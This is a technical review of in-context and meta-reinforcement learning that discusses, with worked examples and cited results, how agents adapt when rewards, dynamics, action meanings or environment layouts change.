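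The ant's directions form a circle, with the highest angles next to the lowest, so the held-out directions have trained directions on both sides. This makes the test closer to interpolation than the word "higher" suggests. S-ICQL kept 82% of its reward. An ant that ran in the nearest trained direction would keep about 98% if a tenth of the circle were missing, and 64% if half were.

The results don't include the score of an agent trained directly on the held-out targets. One method beat the other seven under the shift, but all eight could still be far from the best the robot can do.

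### Running backwards

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used exactly that yardstick. Their consistency score is

(R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained),

where R is the return on the test task. A score of 1 means that the adapted agent does as well as one trained from scratch on the test task. A score of 0 means that it does no better than an untrained network.

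Xiong and colleagues divided the cheetah's target speeds into six bands, from −3 to 3, with negative speeds meaning backwards. Each agent trained on one band and was tested on a task from another, which gives 30 combinations, 18 of which reverse the direction of running. They ran RL² and VariBAD in two ways. In the first, the weights stayed fixed and the agent could adapt only through its context. In the second, ordinary reinforcement learning kept updating the weights during the test. They also included MAML, which always adapts by updating its weights, starting from meta-trained values that make adaptation quick.

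| Agent | Cheetah, new speed band | Cheetah, from set speed to maximum distance | Point, new goal area | Point, new goal area, reward only near goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL², context only | 0.00 | 0.22 | −0.49 | 0.05 |
| RL², weight updates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| VariBAD, context only | −0.05 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| VariBAD, weight updates | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| MAML | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

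On the new speed bands, both agents using context alone scored about the same on average as an untrained network. They managed part of the task when the speed changed only a little. With weight updates, VariBAD did about as well as an agent trained from scratch, but the updates ran for two million steps, or 10,000 episodes, while context adaptation uses at most a few episodes. The high scores after weight updates show that the network can be retrained for the new target, but they are not evidence of adaptation in context.

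Even retraining was often slow when the direction reversed. Xiong and colleagues found that starting from the meta-trained network was generally faster than starting from scratch if |b − a| < |b|, where a is the middle of the training band and b is the middle of the test band. Moving from a band around 1.5 to one around 2.5 meets this condition, because 1 is less than 2.5. A reversal does not, because |b − a| then equals |a| + |b|, which is greater than |b|. By this rule, an agent trained to run forwards would take longer to learn to run backwards than an untrained one. The rule has at least one limit. When the task was to run as far as possible instead of holding a set speed, Xiong and colleagues found that agents trained in one direction transferred surprisingly well to the other, perhaps because they had already learned to run fast.

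The moving point is a simpler task, which makes the failure on it more damaging. The point starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a hidden goal on the edge. The reward is the negative of its distance to the goal, so every step shows whether it is getting closer. Agents trained on goals in one quarter of the circle scored below zero when the goal was in another quarter, meaning they did worse than an untrained network. They had not learned to use the reward to recognise that they were going the wrong way. In training, they had needed it only to locate the goal within a familiar quarter.

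Weight updates need useful evidence too. When the point received a reward only near the goal, MAML searched the old goal area and found no reward, so its gradients stayed at zero. VariBAD, trained on goals to the left and tested on goals to the right, kept taking the same path to the left while its weights were fixed. Once updates began, it wandered and sometimes reached the right side by chance.

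Updating the weights also requires someone to decide when to start. When Xiong and colleagues left updates on all the time, performance sometimes dipped slightly on familiar tasks. They would prefer an agent that detects the shift itself, but did not build one.

### Working out the reward by regression

The most promising recent approach keeps the weights fixed and builds a general method of inferring rewards into the agent. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, start from behaviour foundation models, which learn a large family of behaviours without any reward labels. Such a model learns a list of features φ(s) for each state, and a policy π(a | s, z) that tries to maximise the reward φ(s)·z for any list of weights z. When a new task produces rewards r₁, r₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, the agent chooses the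 z that minimises

∑ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)²

and acts on the policy for that z. This is ordinary linear regression. If one of the features were forward speed, for instance, a reward for walking backwards would simply give it a negative weight. The new reward does not have to resemble any reward from training, but the features have to be able to express it, and the policy has to have learned the behaviour that it calls for.

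Grigsby and colleagues first compared standard meta-reinforcement learning with a behaviour foundation model in a 9×9 grid where each cell gives a random reward. Standard meta-reinforcement learning handled new rewards only after training on many reward functions. The behaviour foundation model needed no reward labels, but its performance collapsed when training included several environments with different layouts. Their agent, MetaBFM, combines the two approaches and adds a learned estimate of which environment it is in. Its designers can set it to follow rewards like a standard meta-trained agent, to explore, or to infer the reward by regression.

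They then trained a simulated two-legged walker in 10,000 variations of its body, always with a reward for walking forwards. In the test, they rewarded it for walking backwards, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The standard meta-trained agent failed to follow any of the three new rewards. The reward for walking backwards is zero at full forward walking speed and half its maximum for standing upright and still, so the agent would have scored clearly higher by just stopping. With regression, MetaBFM kept improving well past the two episodes per task it had in training, but it scored noticeably lower on ordinary forward walking.

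A navigation test gave much the same result. Agents trained on goals in three quarters of a circle, in winds from every direction, and then had to find goals in the missing quarter. The agent using regression significantly outperformed the standard one and was still improving after 20 episodes, although training had allowed only three per task. RL² and VariBAD had failed on this kind of shift in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but here the agent adapted without any change to its weights.

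After training on 45 manipulation tasks with a simulated robot arm, MetaBFM failed on five held-out tasks, whichever way it handled rewards. It did learn to move the gripper to hidden targets in all 50 environments, but Grigsby and colleagues had placed those targets near positions the arm had already visited while exploring. This was a fair test of reward inference, because the behaviour was available and only the reward was new. The agent can put practised behaviour to a new use, but it has not been shown to develop unfamiliar behaviour when a reward requires it. Its designers also still choose when it should stop relying on behaviour it learned earlier.

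### A penalty in plain sight

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a stark failure to use rewards. An agent must visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order it does not know in advance. It earns a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties.

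The agent could observe its negative rewards, navigate the world and keep up with its partner, so neither missing information nor a lack of skill explains the failure. When the partner is always right during training, following it earns the full reward, so the agent doesn't learn to leave in response to a penalty. Adding some unreliable partners to the training would probably teach it to do so, by making a rare case common, as with the even arms of the bandit.

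## When the dynamics or the controls change

Changing the controls is a special case of changing the dynamics. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) change, but every movement the agent could make before is still available under some button. An agent that knows where the goal is will still walk away from it if the button for "left" now moves it right. To recover, it has to notice what its actions do and choose them accordingly. Controls are the simplest case to start with, because an agent that fails with rearranged buttons has failed only to learn which button does what.

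### Fifty actions in a new order

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Algorithm Distillation. Their dark room has one hidden goal, and each action is a sequence of three moves chosen from up, down, left, right and staying put, which gives 5³ = 125 actions. Crossing the goal earns the agent a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Sinii and colleagues picked 50 actions at random for training and kept the other 75 for testing. The training histories came from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each state.

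Algorithm Distillation coped with goals it had never trained on, but its success rate dropped in two tests where Sinii and colleagues changed the actions while keeping their number at 50. In one test they shuffled the training actions, so that the network's seventh output, for example, triggered a different sequence of moves. In the other they replaced all the actions with unseen ones.

The likely cause is the network's final layer, which has one output for each action. In training, the seventh output always produced the same moves, so the network could store that fact in its weights instead of inferring it from the context. It did have to infer the goal from the context, because the goal differed from room to room.

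Q-learning itself would not have this problem, because it treats actions as arbitrary labels and learns a shuffled set as quickly as the original. But none of the histories the transformer learned to imitate contained a seventh action that moved the agent the wrong way.

*Breaking the Grid* (2026) tested three reinforcement-learning methods that don't learn in context, and all three also failed when the actuators in a maze were shuffled. This is unsurprising, since those agents couldn't adapt after training. Algorithm Distillation's failure is more surprising, because its context recorded what each shuffled action had done.

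Sinii and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Algorithm Distillation on shuffled action sets, so that no output had a fixed meaning and the network should have had to infer the meanings from its context. This version did no better on shuffled actions than the original model, and if anything slightly worse. They conclude that the model's design has to enforce invariance to the order of the actions.

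This conclusion may be too strong. The researchers left the rest of the training set-up unchanged, although they say that Algorithm Distillation is particularly sensitive to its settings. Fifty actions also have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so a network that sees a sample of them has a lot to learn. The experiment does show that varying the controls in training is not always enough to make an agent infer them.

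### Taking the meaning out of the actions

The paper's solution, Headless-AD, removes the model's final layer and changes how the model receives and chooses actions. At the start of every training step, the training program gives each action i a new random vector eᵢ and replaces every action in the history with its vector. The vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Since they change at every training step, the weights cannot link any of them to a particular movement. To learn what an action does, the model has to find its vector in the history and check what happened next.

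The input also begins with the vectors for all available actions. Without them, the model would have no information about actions it has not tried.

Finally, the model outputs a single vector â instead of a score for each action. The probability of choosing action i depends on how well â matches its vector:

P(aᵢ) = exp(â·eᵢ) / ∑ⱼ exp(â·eⱼ).

Training raises this probability for the action that Q-learning took, which lowers it for the others. An extra constant controls how sharply the model separates the actions. The formula works for any number of actions, so the same weights can handle 50 or 125. At test time, the program draws one set of vectors at the start and keeps it throughout.

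Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on only 50 actions. It kept its performance when they shuffled those actions, replaced them, or offered all 125 at once. On the larger action sets, it outperformed versions of Algorithm Distillation trained from scratch on those sets. Its success rate averaged 0.87 across all the action sets.

The model was also tested on bandits. It was trained on Thompson sampling histories from problems with 4 to 20 arms, and it still matched that algorithm on problems with 50 arms. The table compares the full model with three altered versions. In the bandit columns, a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches Thompson sampling.

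| Version | Dark room, success rate | Bandits, average | Bandits with 50 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Headless-AD | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| No list of available actions | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Random vectors not at right angles | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Trained to copy the right vector by squared error | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The list of actions matters most when there are many arms, because the model cannot waste pulls searching blindly. The training loss matters even more in the dark room, where the version trained with squared error did about as well as random play. All four versions use random vectors, so the table does not show how much the randomness alone contributes. Algorithm Distillation's failure on shuffled training sets suggests that removing the actions' fixed meanings was necessary, but that the model also needed an output that could point to an action in its context.

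The random division into training and test actions made the test easier than it sounds. Away from the walls, the 125 sequences lead to only 25 different cells, because many of them, such as up-left-stay and left-stay-up, end in the same place. With 50 training actions drawn at random, about 85% of the held-out actions would share their endpoint with at least one training action. Sinii and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a stricter test, in which Headless-AD trained on actions that moved the agent 0, 1 or 3 cells and had to use actions that moved it 2. Its success rate fell slightly but stayed well above those of random play and Algorithm Distillation. This is better evidence, but the model could still have been interpolating, since 2 lies between 1 and 3, and holding out the longest moves would have been a harder test.

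Headless-AD learns what an action does by trying it, and in the dark room it tried 57 different actions on average. Sinii and colleagues warn that such an agent could do something harmful before learning not to. According to *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025), using new actions without further training, after seeing only a few examples of their effects, is still an open challenge.

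The comparison suggests that an agent infers from its context only what training forced it to infer. Algorithm Distillation had to infer goals and learned to do so, while Headless-AD also had to infer the effects of actions and learned both. But shuffled actions are not a new obstacle for Headless-AD, which was designed to handle them and trained with new action embeddings at every step.

### Five buttons and one corner

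Lee and colleagues tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on scrambled buttons. This is another test of changed controls, though they describe it as generalisation to new dynamics. The room, the walls and the available movements stay the same, and the goal is always in the same corner.

Given 100 random interactions with each of the 20 held-out scramblings of the controls, the model found the optimal policy every time. It earned a return of 83, which is the maximum because an episode lasts 100 steps and the far corner is 18 moves from the start. When it had to collect its own experience, it was close to optimal after one episode. The model has an ordinary output layer with one output per action, so a network does not always need a special design to learn rearranged controls.

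However, this task is much easier than the one Algorithm Distillation failed. Five buttons have only 120 possible orders, and because the goal was fixed, the model had nothing else to infer. It also needed only three of the buttons, two to approach the corner and one to stay there. The 120 orders therefore form pairs that differ only in the two buttons that move the agent away from the goal, and both orders in a pair require the same behaviour. If the model trained on all 100 remaining orders, about 84% of the test orders were paired with one it had seen in training.

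The model could therefore have solved most of the test by recognising tasks it already knew. On the same assumption, about three of the 20 orders had no counterpart in training, and the model solved those too. It had probably learned to identify each button separately, much as the agent in Dark Key-to-Door learns the locations of the key and the door separately.

### A dynamics result that is about speed

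Hoppmann and Scholz report that VariBAD, the agent with a separate belief about its task, does badly on out-of-distribution tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for robots. They give its total reward as between −100 and −300, compared with a steady −100 or so for a transformer agent called TrMRL. This result does not necessarily show how the agents handle unfamiliar physics.

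The original experiment, in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022), was narrower and used only the simulated cheetah. The cheetah trained on target speeds between 0 and 3, then had to reach 20 target speeds between 3 and 4. Only the reward changed, not the robot's body, its motors or the ground, so the result belongs with the other tests of running faster than in training.

The paper credits TrMRL with a robust adaptation strategy and suggests that its rivals had memorised aspects of the usual range of speeds. The much simpler strategy of always running at 3, the fastest speed in training, could have earned a similar score. The test speeds average 3.5, so an agent using it would be too slow by 0.5 on average and would lose 100 points over 200 steps, the length of an episode in Xiong and colleagues' cheetah tests.

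VariBAD did worse, scoring −300, which is an average error of 1.5 per step on the same assumption about episode length. The paper attributes this to a task encoding that does not produce useful representations of unfamiliar tasks, which is consistent with the limits VariBAD's designers anticipated. Neither agent's score measures how it would handle a heavier body or a slippery floor.

### When one policy fits every version

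Many other tests change the physics. Designers vary a robot's mass, motor strength or gravity, then check whether an agent still performs well. The agent may be able to do so without learning anything about the change.

In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call a set of environments overlapping if a single policy that ignores the hidden settings can do well in all of them. For example, someone carrying a box of unknown weight to a door walks the same way whether it weighs two kilograms or four. In a non-overlapping set, every policy without memory does noticeably badly in at least one environment. They class variations in gravity and motor strength for a simulated walker as overlapping. Reversed or swapped motors are typical non-overlapping cases.

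A corridor shows why reversal is different. Suppose the agent has to go right, but in half of the episodes its two buttons are swapped. If it presses "right" with probability q at each step, whatever has happened so far, its average progress per step is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

with normal buttons and 1 − 2q with swapped ones. These add up to zero, so anything it gains in one version it loses in the other. It can do well in both only by remembering what its button presses did.

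Benad and colleagues built a set of test environments around such cases. Their agent encodes its recent transitions into a short description of the hidden dynamics, which it learned to do in training by predicting the next change of state. A second network uses this description to generate some of the policy's weights, and the agent is not trained further during the test. On held-out settings, it scored 58.1% higher on average than a single policy trained across all the variations, and 11.5% higher than an agent given the true settings as an extra input. Knowing the dynamics was therefore not enough to perform best, which fits the earlier distinction between inferring a task and having a policy that can use the inference.

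Even here, the agent almost certainly practised with both normal and reversed motors, since those are the only two options and it trained on 20 settings in each environment. The held-out settings combine this familiar switch with other features in new ways, such as with a different leg length. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can tell two incompatible modes apart and act on the difference, but not whether it can handle a mode it has never encountered.

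Overlap might also explain why some large models gain little from their context when the physics changes. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 928-million-parameter Decision-Pretrained Transformer on 209 tasks. When given expert demonstrations of unseen tasks, the model beat its predecessor by 63% on robot-arm tasks but by only 4% on MuJoCo robots with varied parameters. There may have been less to improve on the MuJoCo tasks, though. The demonstrations also show the model good behaviour directly, so these scores measure something easier than learning by trial and error.

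### When the state gives the answer away

Even if the dynamics vary a lot, an agent may not need its history to identify them. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with predictive headroom, which is the amount of information the hidden dynamics add about the next state when the current state and action are already known.

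Let θ stand for the hidden dynamics, for example the direction and strength of a wind. T_θ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state according to someone who knows θ. Someone who does not know θ can do no better than average these probabilities over the values of θ that are plausible given s and a. Call this average T̄(s′ | s, a). The headroom is

E[ D_KL( T_θ(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a) ) ] = I(θ; s′ | s, a),

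where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average runs over the states, actions and hidden dynamics in the collected data. The right-hand side is the standard notation for the same quantity as conditional mutual information.

If the agent in the corridor presses its buttons at random, its position carries no information about whether they are swapped. Away from the ends, someone who doesn't know whether they are swapped has to give left and right a probability of one half each, while someone who knows can predict the move with certainty. The headroom is then ln 2, or about 0.69.

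Smirnov and colleagues' main example is a small grid with a hidden wind. After each action, the wind may push the agent one cell along each axis unless a wall blocks it. The wind's direction and strength vary between episodes but stay fixed within each one. The researchers collected 5,000 episodes of random actions and compared three quantities in this environment and two others. In Resistance, actions fail with a hidden probability of up to 90%. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point.

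| Environment | All states weighted equally | Visited states, hidden settings weighted as designed | Visited states, hidden settings weighted by the evidence in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The first figure for Wind, 0.871, gives equal weight to every interior cell, direction, action and wind. A designer looking at the simulator might get the same impression. The figure falls to 0.620 at the states the agent visits. An agent that the wind has pushed against a wall stays there, where the wind has less visible effect.

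The fall from 0.620 to 0.077 has a different cause, which is that the agent's position is evidence about the wind. An agent in the top right corner, for example, was probably blown there by a wind towards the top right. Once the calculation weights each wind by how often it brought the agent to that state, knowing the true wind adds very little. The final figure is the predictive headroom, and it is 9% of the first figure.

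Headroom can be low for different reasons in the other environments. In Resistance, learning the failure rate barely changes the prediction for a single step, so there was little to gain. Attractor resembles Wind, except that the evidence is mostly in the point's velocity. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the point to a random position every ten steps but let it keep its velocity, the headroom rose only from 0.112 to 0.143. When they also set the velocity to zero, the headroom rose to 0.473.

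Resets had an even larger effect on Wind, where placing the agent in a random cell every two steps raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.723. Resets also change which cells the agent visits, so not all of the increase comes from removing evidence. Episodes in Wind end when the agent reaches the goal, so winds that keep it away produce longer episodes and carry more weight in the data. This alone could lower the headroom somewhat, but Attractor has episodes of fixed length and shows a similar drop.

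An in-context reinforcement learning agent can cope with a hidden wind without any memory of earlier steps. During training, it could learn that being near the right-hand wall usually means the wind is blowing to the right, and steer left whenever it is there. Its success under many different winds would look like adaptation, but erasing its history would make little difference to its performance.

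Smirnov and colleagues studied only prediction. They chose all actions at random and neither trained a policy nor compared returns. A trained agent would visit different states, so its headroom could be higher or lower than the figures in the table. They also looked only one step ahead, in simulators whose exact probabilities they knew. Better prediction does not always mean better control. For example, knowing the weight of a box would help someone predict how fast they will walk while carrying it, but they would still take the same route to the door.

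### What a convincing test needs

Headroom and overlap cover different weaknesses, so a good test of adaptation to new dynamics has to check both. It should show that a policy without memory fails. It should also measure the headroom while the tested agent acts, because figures from random actions may not apply. A direct check is to erase the agent's history during the test but keep its current state. If its performance hardly changes, it was not learning from the context. The reward should stay the same throughout, unlike in the cheetah comparison, so that a failure can only come from the dynamics.

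The choice of training tasks matters just as much. It would be better to hold out a whole kind of change than a random selection of settings, because most of the random settings may call for behaviour that the agent has already practised, as Lee and colleagues' button settings probably did. For example, an agent could train in rooms where "up" and "down" are sometimes swapped but "left" and "right" never are, and then be tested with "left" and "right" swapped. It would have practised noticing and correcting for a reversal, but would now have to do so with buttons that had always been reliable.

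The results also need an upper and a lower reference point. Xiong and colleagues' yardstick, a network trained directly on the test task, provides the upper one. The best policy from training, applied unchanged, provides the lower one by showing how much reward an agent can get without adapting. Scores should then rise from one episode to the next as the agent gathers evidence. The change should be in place from the start of the task, since a change midway also tests whether the agent can discard what it has already learned.

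Sinii and colleagues' test with shuffled actions comes closest to this standard among the experiments here, at least for the original Algorithm Distillation. It was trained without shuffled controls, the reward did not change, and a policy that relied on the old meanings of the actions would often move the wrong way. Algorithm Distillation's success rate fell, even though its history contained the evidence needed to work out the new meanings.

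## When the obstacle appears after the agent has learned the task

Suppose an agent in the dark room has found the key and the door and has walked the same path between them for twenty episodes. In the twenty-first, a wall blocks that path. The agent's context still accurately records the earlier episodes, but part of it is now misleading because it shows the agent taking a path that is no longer open.

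RL² resets the network's memory whenever the task changes, so an agent starting a new task has no outdated evidence to mislead it. When a wall appears after the agent has learned the task, the memory isn't reset, and the agent has to notice the change and work out which parts of its record still hold. The key, the door and the buttons are unchanged and only one passage is blocked, so an agent that forgot everything would lose a lot of information it still needs.

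Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey research on agents whose world changes while they are using their context. They call a piece of context valid if the agent decides better with it than without it. They write the value of an item c at time t as

ν_t(c) = E[Q_t(s, a | C) − Q_t(s, a | C without c)],

where Q_t is the future reward that the fixed policy can expect in the environment as it is at that moment. Stale context is evidence that used to help and now has a negative value. Age alone does not make evidence stale, since the record of the old path becomes useful again if the wall comes down.

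### How many failures it takes to give up a route

Suppose route A has worked 20 times out of 20, and the agent knows that route B works 60% of the time. It estimates A's chance of success as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), the same rule as for the coin of unknown bias, which gives 21/22, or 95%. Then a wall permanently blocks A. After k failures the estimate is 21/(22 + k), which equals 60% at 13 failures and drops below 60% at 14, so the agent walks into the wall 14 times before it tries B.

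An agent that counts only its last five trials of A starts with an estimate of 6/7. One failure lowers it to 5/7 and a second to 4/7, or 57%, so the agent switches after two failures. Each trial on the closed route loses 0.6 of an expected success, so the full-history agent loses 8.4 expected successes in total and the short-memory agent loses 1.2. After 200 straight successes, the full-history agent would need 134 failures before switching, while the short-memory agent would still need only two.

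A short memory can also make the agent abandon the better route. Suppose A never closes but works only 90% of the time. Starting from a run of successes, it takes about 39 trials on average before two out of five consecutive trials fail by chance. The agent then moves to B. Because it has stopped trying A, its last five results there never change, and it stays with the worse route permanently.

The right memory length therefore depends on how often routes closed in meta-training. Suppose that open routes in training worked 95% of the time, and that each route had a probability h of closing for good before any given trial. A closed route always fails and an open one fails 5% of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds that the route has closed by 20. After k failures in a row, these odds are roughly

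h · 20ᵏ to 1,

and B becomes the better choice once they pass about 0.6 to 1. If h is one in 100, this takes two failures. If h is one in 10,000 it takes three, and at one in a million it takes five. The length of the earlier run of successes makes no difference, because those successes only show that the route was open at the time.

The full-history agent in effect sets h to zero, so it can explain the failures only by gradually lowering its estimate of A's reliability.

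Even rare closures in training would thus be enough for a Bayes-optimal agent to recover quickly, although a real network would have to see them often enough to learn from them. Run and Ding suggest checking whether a training set contains cases where useful context becomes invalid, and whether training rewards the agent for changing its behaviour when that happens. They want the old and new evidence to appear in the same context window. A data set may cover a huge number of tasks and still teach only task inference if each window comes from a task that never changes.

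### Three questions about a change

Run and Ding classify changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is to the agent. The change may affect the reward, the dynamics, what the agent can observe, or the meaning of its actions. Sinii and colleagues changed the meaning of actions, but between training and test. A wall changes the dynamics at one spot.

How the change unfolds determines what kind of memory helps.

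| Pattern | Example on route A | Useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | A wall appears overnight | Drops old evidence quickly |
| Gradual | The path floods a little more often each month | Gives recent trials more weight |
| Recurring | A gate is locked on some days and open on others | Keeps old evidence and retrieves it when it applies again |
| Expanding | Passages appear that were never there before | Recognises what it has no evidence about and explores |

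The five-trial agent does well in the first row but badly in the third, where it has to learn about the gate again each time. Run and Ding call this over-forgetting. They call the full-history agent's problem context inertia, meaning that it sees the new results but is slow to change its behaviour. A related failure, stale imitation, is specific to agents trained to copy successful behaviour. Twenty perfect episodes from before the obstacle appeared give such an agent a clear example to copy, but that behaviour no longer works.

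Visibility matters because if a sign read "route closed", the agent would only have to follow an instruction. In the dark room the agent has to bump into the wall to find it, but it sees its own coordinates and can tell at once that it did not move. An agent that saw only its total reward at the end of each episode would find it harder to detect the wall, since a missing reward could also mean that the door had moved.

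Most tests of in-context learners measure average return or performance on held-out tasks, and Run and Ding argue that neither is enough to show that an agent adapts to change. For example, suppose two agents each play 100 episodes, and a wall appears after the 80th. One reaches the door in every episode before the wall appears and in none afterwards. The other reaches it in 80% of episodes both before and after. Both average 0.8, but only the second can cope with the wall. Tests in held-out rooms also miss the problem, because an agent that starts each room with an empty context never has to decide which of its evidence to discount. The same is true if the tester clears the context when the change occurs.

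They recommend reporting the whole curve, including the recovery time, which is the number of episodes after the change until the agent's average return over a short window reaches a set fraction of the best possible. They also propose a more direct test for stale context. In a single situation after the change, the tester gives the agent four versions of its context: none at all, current evidence only, that evidence plus successful episodes from before the change, and the actual history cut off at the moment of the change. If the agent does worse when the old successes are added, they must be misleading it, because the current evidence is the same in both versions and slow learning alone would not produce the difference.

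This is a strong design, but the added episodes need to show the agent performing well. Run and Ding point out that weak stale evidence is too easy to ignore. For the blocked route, the added episodes should be the twenty perfect walks rather than a few early attempts that happened to pass through the same cell.

### Agents whose world changed

Rentschler and Roberts ran roughly this kind of experiment in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025). They fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with reinforcement learning across many episodes of a grid-world game, so that it learned to improve from its context. In the test, the map changed without warning at episode 30. Over 50 trials, the agent's reward dropped at the change and then recovered almost fully. They plot the recovery but don't state how long it took.

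The result shows that a transformer can recover from a change while its context still holds evidence from the old map. However, the maps also changed every 20 to 40 episodes during training. The test change came at episode 30, in the middle of that range, so the agent had practised recovering from such changes at about that time. In the route example's terms, h was far from zero. Testing a first change at episode 200, or two changes in quick succession, would better show whether the agent reacts to the evidence or has partly learned when to expect changes.

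Rentschler and Roberts also had to force the agent to explore. When a route is blocked, an agent made to try random moves will sometimes find the way round the wall even if it still expects the old path to work. A change of map also differs from a single new wall. The less the new map has in common with the old one, the better an agent can do by forgetting everything. After a single new wall, an agent does better if it forgets only the blocked passage and remembers the rest.

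*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that transformers can approximate the strategies that specialised algorithms use in changing environments, with nearly the lowest possible dynamic regret, and that they can learn to do so in the in-context setting. Dynamic regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a policy that is always the best for the current environment. In the route example, it is the 8.4 or 1.2 successes that the agents lose before they switch. In the paper's experiments, transformers matched or outperformed such specialised algorithms.

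So the architecture does not stop an agent from discarding old evidence. But the proof concerns what a transformer can learn from suitable training, and gives no reason to expect the same behaviour from one trained only on rooms that never changed.

In this literature, "lifelong" does not always refer to a change during an agent's lifetime. Xu, Li and Ren (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning*, train a transformer to infer a probability distribution over the best policy from its context, and the agent samples its actions from that distribution. They address differences between the training tasks and the test tasks, which can be present from the agent's first step, before it has learned anything that could become outdated. Run and Ding nonetheless cite this work, along with later work on "continual" in-context reinforcement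 learning, as moving towards training on worlds that change.

### Planning a way round

Algorithm Distillation has a further handicap when a route closes, because it imitates an algorithm that changes its behaviour slowly. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that standard algorithms update their policies in small steps, and that some deliberately prevent large ones. Such an algorithm may repeat its old actions for some time after it discovers something useful, and a model that imitates it faithfully does the same.

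Their method, Distillation for In-Context Planning, gives the transformer an additional task. As well as predicting the source algorithm's next action, it has to predict what would follow from a given action: the reward, the next observation and the total reward for the rest of the episode. Training minimises

L = L_imitation + λ · L_dynamics,

where λ sets the weight of the second task. The slowness of the source algorithm affects which moves appear in the history, but not what each move did, so the transformer can learn the dynamics without learning to be slow.

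Before each move in the dark room, the agent considers all five actions and predicts where each would lead. It then considers the next five from each of those positions, and so on. After each round it keeps the ten most promising plans, ranked by

r̂_t + … + r̂_{s−1} + R̂_s,

which is the predicted reward along the plan plus the predicted total from its last step to the end of the episode. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again.

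Son and colleagues tested this in three versions of the dark room, including Dark Key-to-Door, and planning consistently improved on imitation alone. The gains were less consistent on simulated robot-arm tasks. Adding planning to the In-Context Decision Transformer, an imitator that makes high-level decisions covering several actions, raised its success rate from 76% to 87% at inserting a peg and from 94% to 100% at pushing an object. Adding it to Algorithm Distillation raised the peg score from 73% to 83% but slightly lowered the scores for reaching and pushing. A model that learned to predict outcomes but didn't use the predictions to plan performed about as well as an ordinary imitator, so the benefit came from using the predictions.

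In principle, this is what an agent needs when it meets a new wall. After bumping into the wall once, it predicts that the same move will fail again. Every plan that goes through that cell then loses its predicted reward, and a plan that goes around the wall ranks highest. The agent could reach the door in the same episode, without waiting for the old route's average reward to fall.

This depends on the model changing its prediction after a single bump, and the prediction comes from the same context as everything else. If the agent has made the move successfully 20 times and the model simply averages, one failure leaves the predicted chance of success at 21/23, or 91%. Planning would then still rely on stale evidence, but about the outcome of a move rather than the value of a route. Son and colleagues found that longer contexts made predictions more accurate, but they measured this on tasks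 that stayed fixed. After a change, a longer context also contains more past successes with moves that no longer work. They leave changing dynamics to future work.

How easily a model can revise its prediction also depends on whether its training included walls. *Before We Adapt* (2026) separates the rules of an environment from its layout, and uses four connected rooms to study whether learned models carry over when only the layout changes. For an agent trained in rooms with walls, the blocked path is a new layout under familiar rules, but if an agent was trained only in the open dark room, a move that fails in the middle of the floor breaks the rules it learned.

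### When the predictions are wrong

If the model still predicts the path is open, planning again after every move does not help, because the agent is in the same cell, makes the same prediction and walks into the wall again. Run and Ding warn that such an agent can plan confidently under the wrong dynamics. Even a correct prediction for the next move may not be enough, because the ranking also includes R̂, the predicted total reward for the rest of the episode. The cells just before the wall led to the door in twenty earlier episodes, so an outdated R̂ could keep leading the agent back to them.

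Small errors also add up over a long plan. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an 18-step plan is entirely right only about 40% of the time. Carrying out one action at a time limits the damage from random errors, but not from an error that the model repeats at every step.

A limited context puts some limit on the delay. In the dark rooms, Son and colleagues' agents had a context of four episodes, so the last record of the open path would drop out of the context four episodes after the wall appeared. But if the agent did not reach the door in any of those episodes, it would also lose its record of where the door was.

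If the model wrongly predicts that a path is open, the agent discovers the error when it tries the path and fails. The opposite error can last much longer. If someone removes the wall and the model still predicts that it is there, the agent has no reason to go near it and so never collects the evidence that would correct the prediction. The five-trial agent that gave up on route A was stuck for the same reason. In both cases the agent needs to retry an apparently bad option now and then, and it will learn to do so only if closed routes sometimes reopened in training.

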